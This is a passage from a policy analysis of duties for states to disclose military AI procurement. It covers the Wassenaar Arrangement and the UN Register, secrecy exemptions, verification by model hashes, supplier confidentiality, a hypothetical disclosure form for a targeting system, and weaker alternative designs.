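The Register's history is discouraging for a duty to disclose military AI procurement because even mild proposals failed. They would have added totals for tanks, ships and other large weapons to a voluntary system. A proposal in Wassenaar would likely face fewer objectors because China, Egypt and Iran are not members, though Russia is. Kervers favoured expanding the Register, so this account may not present the objectors' reasons fully.

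### The consensus rule

Russia could refuse a reporting duty, as it has refused new entries on the control lists. The United States might refuse one too. It supported the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), which affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. A year later it opposed the follow-up, resolution 80/58, which arranged a three-day meeting to discuss the subject. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it, and Argentina, another Wassenaar member, abstained.

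The US delegation said the resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that objects to a meeting on those grounds seems unlikely to accept a duty to report its military AI procurement. It might still accept confidential exchanges. Chalmers and Greene noted in 1997 that the United States often seemed sceptical of the public Register while arguing for more detailed confidential exchanges within Wassenaar.

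Willing states could go ahead without the others. Chalmers and Greene proposed a "fast track" coalition of this kind for the Register, and Wassenaar minus one works in much the same way for export controls. But this approach suits controls better than disclosure. The main suppliers of a machine can keep it from a buyer by all refusing to sell it, even if Russia objects. If 30 states publish their military AI purchases and Russia, China and the United States don't, the reports leave out the forces that other governments most want to know about.

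### Secrecy and defence exemptions

A rival can learn from a reported purchase what a military can do and what it still can't. Suppose a navy reports buying software that finds submarines in sonar recordings, and a year later reports buying a second product for shallow water. A rival would reasonably guess that the first product works badly near the coast.

Marijan warns that too much openness about how an AI system works could also help attackers poison its data or interfere with its operation. For instance, if a report named an open-weight model, a rival could download the same model and search for camouflage patterns that fool it.

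Procurement law generally allows governments to keep military purchases secret. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement opens many public contracts to foreign bidders and requires governments to announce the winners. But a government can withhold any information if it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests in buying arms, or in purchases indispensable for national defence. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly lets EU states withhold information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. It also lets them depart from EU rules, including those on open tendering, if they consider this necessary to protect those interests in producing or trading arms.

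Neither exemption forbids disclosure, so a ministry can still publish what it buys, and its government can accept a reporting commitment elsewhere. The EU bypassed Russia's veto on new export controls by adding them to its own list, but Article 346 makes it much harder to use EU law to force an unwilling member state to report its military AI.

The EU exemption for arms also does not cover everything that armed forces buy. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered a turntable for electromagnetic measurements that the Finnish armed forces had bought without an open tender. It held that equipment with largely identical civilian uses qualifies only if its own design is specifically military. A general language model that an army licenses for planning might fail this test, and ordinary rules on tendering and publication could then apply. The government could still try to withhold particular details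 under the separate protection for information.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that governments have shared information about more dangerous weapons. Marijan points out that some states have disclosed roughly how many nuclear warheads they have. A total reveals much less than a design, so secrecy is a better argument for withholding certain details than for refusing to report at all. However, if states could leave out anything sensitive, as the Arms Trade Treaty allows, they would probably leave out the systems that worry their neighbours most.

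### What counts as a purchase

AI that arrives inside another product or in an update has no clear moment of acquisition, whereas a ministry that buys a tank signs a contract and takes delivery. Goussac and Boulanin also describe "AI as a service", in which the supplier keeps improving the software, usually over a cloud platform, so there may never be a finished product.

A disclosure duty based on contracts would not cover functions that a supplier adds after the contract is signed. For example, an army might buy software that summarises intelligence reports, and the supplier might later add a function that ranks the people named in those reports as possible targets. The army would then have a targeting tool without having signed a new contract or paid anything extra.

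A duty based on use would cover software that a duty based on procurement can miss. Governments could agree on a short list of functions, such as identifying targets, ranking them and guiding weapons, and report whenever a unit first uses software for one of them. The Inter-American convention already has a similar trigger, since its deadline runs from the date a weapon enters the armed forces' inventory. Goussac and Boulanin's definition of military AI also offers a useful boundary, as it covers command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations but leaves out support work such as health services and personnel management.

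Functional definitions can cover too much, as Wassenaar members learned from their 2013 entries on intrusion software. This is less harmful in a reporting rule, where it mostly produces extra paperwork, than in an export control, where it can hold up legitimate shipments. Keeping the list of functions up to date may be harder. By 2016 the expert groups for the UN Register of Conventional Arms had discussed small arms for 16 years, and even then they recommended only a trial of a separate reporting form.

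### Faster purchasing

Traditional military procurement has many stages at which disclosure could be required. Goussac and Boulanin divide it into six phases, from assessing what the forces need to reviewing what they received, with formal decisions along the way. It can also take decades. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. By contrast, representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months.

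Governments are now trying to buy military AI faster. In January 2026, the US Secretary of War ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Speed matters because, as Ukraine has shown, an opponent can develop countermeasures to a new AI system within months. But the slow procurement steps that ministries want to shorten also serve as checks. Each time a step is removed, officials have one fewer occasion when they must record what the ministry is buying and why.

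Annual reports would also go out of date quickly. If a supplier updates a model every two weeks, the ministry will use about 26 versions between reports, and the one it last reported may no longer be in service.

Goussac and Boulanin argue that repeated short cycles can make responsibility clearer if ministries build accountability into each decision. A ministry could use the model inventory that Argüello recommends and send a notice only when the function, main supplier or human role changes. Most of the 26 updates would then need no notice. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons, and those reviews could trigger a report. However, a government in a hurry might skip the inventory as well, or treat a major change as a routine update.

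### Checking a report

Disclosures of AI models are harder for inspectors to verify than disclosures of tanks, which they can count in a depot. An army can copy a model file to a thousand computers in an afternoon, and two command vehicles that look identical may run completely different software.

A technical check could solve part of the problem. A ministry could submit a hash of the model with its report. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of a file. An inspector who later visited a command post could compute the hash of the model there, and a match would show that the army was using the declared model. But few armies would give foreign inspectors access to the computers. Even with access, inspectors could not rule out an undeclared model on another computer, and the ministry would have to submit a new hash after every update.

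The Register has no inspections, so reports are checked by comparing the exporter's figures with the importer's. This works poorly even for large weapons. Chalmers and Greene found that exporters reported 96 transfers to other participating states in 1997, but only 40 of these, or 42 per cent, matched what the importer had reported. Hungary reported importing 100 tanks from Belarus, which had reported no exports to Hungary. Domestic purchases cannot be checked this way because there is no second state to report them.

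Unverified reports can still have some value, because a government that files a false one risks exposure by a journalist, a former employee or a supplier that advertises its contracts. But that risk is greater in a democracy with an active press than in a closed state, so governments that report honestly would probably reveal more than they learned.

### Suppliers' secrets

Companies don't want competitors to see their prices or technical designs. If an AI company charges Norway twice as much as Denmark for the same software, publishing both prices would cost it money in the next negotiation. A description of how the company adapted its model to radar images could help a competitor copy the method.

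Commercial confidentiality is probably the easiest obstacle to deal with, because a report can be useful without the price per unit or the design. The US Defense Department has for years announced most contracts worth $7.5 million or more, including the company's name and the total value, and companies still compete for them.

Disclosure is harder to require when a subcontractor supplies the model. The ministry's contract may be with a company that builds the whole system, and that company may treat its choice of model as a trade secret or have promised the model's developer not to disclose it. The ministry could require disclosure in future contracts, but it might have to renegotiate existing ones.

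### Members and non-members

A disclosure duty under the Wassenaar Arrangement would bind Japan and South Korea but not China or Israel. If the reports were public, Chinese officers could read about Japan's targeting software without Japan learning anything in return. Members could limit this imbalance by reporting only if non-members filed similar reports, but China could then keep the duty from taking effect by not reporting.

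Sharing the reports only among members would create a worse problem, because Ukraine and Russia both belong to the Arrangement and Ukraine would have to tell Russia which AI its drones use. No Ukrainian government would do that during the war, and Poland or Finland would be little more willing.

Holtom and colleagues see a different inequality, between states that import their weapons and states with their own arms industries. They argue that importers already disclose more, and that treating domestic purchases the same as imports would correct this. The argument is strongest at the UN, where nearly every state could take part. China reports to the Register, though it gives only the number of items exported in each category. It was not among the ten states that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained.

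### A disclosure form for a targeting system

Secrecy is easier to judge entry by entry. Suppose the army of an imaginary Wassenaar member buys software that finds vehicles in drone video and ranks them as possible targets. Its defence ministry might handle a short form like this:

| Entry | Answer | Probable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Finds vehicles in drone video and ranks them as possible targets | Publish |
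| Main supplier | A domestic software company | Publish |
| Contract value | €12 million over three years | Publish |
| Human role | An officer approves each target | Publish |
| First operational use | March 2026 | Publish the year, share the month in confidence |
| Underlying model | A commercial model under licence, with its version number | Share in confidence |
| Units equipped | Six brigades | Share in confidence |
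| Changes of function | An update in July added ships | Share in confidence |
| Test results | Flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian ones | Refuse |
| Known weaknesses | Unreliable in snow | Refuse |

Legislators would learn more from the four entries the ministry would publish in full than from any existing reporting system. They could ask why the army needed the software and who had tested it. The answer on the human role sounds the most reassuring, but it means little without the test results.

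Suppose the drones film 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. The software flags 95 of the military vehicles (100 × 0.95) and 198 of the civilian ones (9,900 × 0.02). About two-thirds of the 293 flagged vehicles are civilian. An officer with two hours to review them all would have about 25 seconds for each.

Legislators would want to know the software's error rates, but publishing them would also help an enemy. The enemy could use the 5 per cent miss rate for military vehicles to judge how well its camouflage works, and the false-alarm rate to estimate how easily a decoy could draw fire. The ministry could instead publish the highest error rate that the contract allows. Legislators could then debate whether that limit was strict enough without the enemy learning how the software actually performed.

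### Weaker designs

Governments that can't agree on a full disclosure duty could try something more limited. The table compares six designs, counting thresholds based on contract value and thresholds based on function as separate designs.

| Design | Obstacles it removes or reduces | Obstacles that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential exchange among members | Commercial confidentiality, some secrecy | Mandate, consensus, definition, verification, speed, and Russia's access to the reports |
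| Threshold by contract value | Some of the paperwork | All the others, and cheap software escapes |
| Threshold by function | Definition, some of the problem of speed | Mandate, consensus, secrecy, verification, unequal burden |
| Published supplier requirements | Mandate, consensus, commercial confidentiality, most secrecy | Verification, and the purchases stay unknown |
| Voluntary reports through the UN | Mandate, consensus, some of the unequal burden | Secrecy, definition, verification, speed, and states may not report |
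| Conditions on export licences | Mandate, consensus, some of the problem of verification | Home-built systems, unequal burden, foreign availability |

Confidential exchange would best fit Wassenaar's existing practices, but it would share the reports with Russia, a member, while keeping them from the public. A smaller group of allies could exclude Russia, though Marijan finds it unclear how willing even allies are to share this information.

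Confidentiality also weakens accountability. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying tanks and other arms from Ukraine to Kenya. Ukraine had recently reported deliveries of such weapons to Kenya in the public Register, and investigators later found that at least some of the arms had gone on to South Sudan. As Holtom and colleagues recount, governments used the information in private talks, but a public debate about Kenya's conduct was possible only because Ukraine's report was public. Governments also tend to report privately once they have that option. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty withheld from the public only 2 of the 54 reports for the first year, but 20 of the 64 reports for 2021 that they had filed by October 2022.

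Thresholds would reduce the number of reports. A threshold based on contract value is simple to apply, but value is a poor guide to military importance. It would require a report on a €50 million payroll system that contained some AI but not on a €200,000 licence for a model that ranks targets. Ministries could also avoid reporting a large contract by splitting it into smaller ones. A threshold based on function would limit reports to the most important uses, but governments might resist it more because those uses are also the most secret.

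**Publishing supplier requirements**, as Goussac and Boulanin recommend, would be the easiest of the six options to start. A ministry could do it without anyone else's consent, and suppliers would benefit from knowing in advance what to build. But outsiders still wouldn't learn what the ministry had bought, or whether it had waived the requirements to get a system sooner.

**Voluntary reports through the UN** could include China and would not need Russian or American consent, since the General Assembly votes by majority. So far, the UN's work on military AI has consisted mainly of reports and talks. The Secretary-General published a first report on the subject in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Governments and non-governmental organisations then met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in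 the Military Domain*). According to UNODA, the resolution behind that meeting calls for a factual summary of the discussions, not data from states. A form for voluntary reports would be a natural next step, but few governments might fill it in, since only four reported domestic arms purchases in 2022.

Individual governments could set conditions on export licences without consensus. If a foreign army wanted to buy an AI-enabled sensor from a Dutch company, the Dutch government could require the army to disclose which model the sensor would run and report any later change of function. The government could also make repairs and updates depend on these disclosures, which would give the buyer a reason to keep reporting and the supplier's engineers a chance to notice a false report.

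The buyer might still choose a supplier that requires less disclosure. Exporters could reduce that risk by agreeing on the same conditions, as some already do with controls that Russia blocks. But the conditions would not apply to what the Netherlands or the United States builds for its own forces, so they would widen the gap that Holtom and colleagues criticise. Importing states would have to explain their military AI to the countries that make it, which would not have to explain their own.
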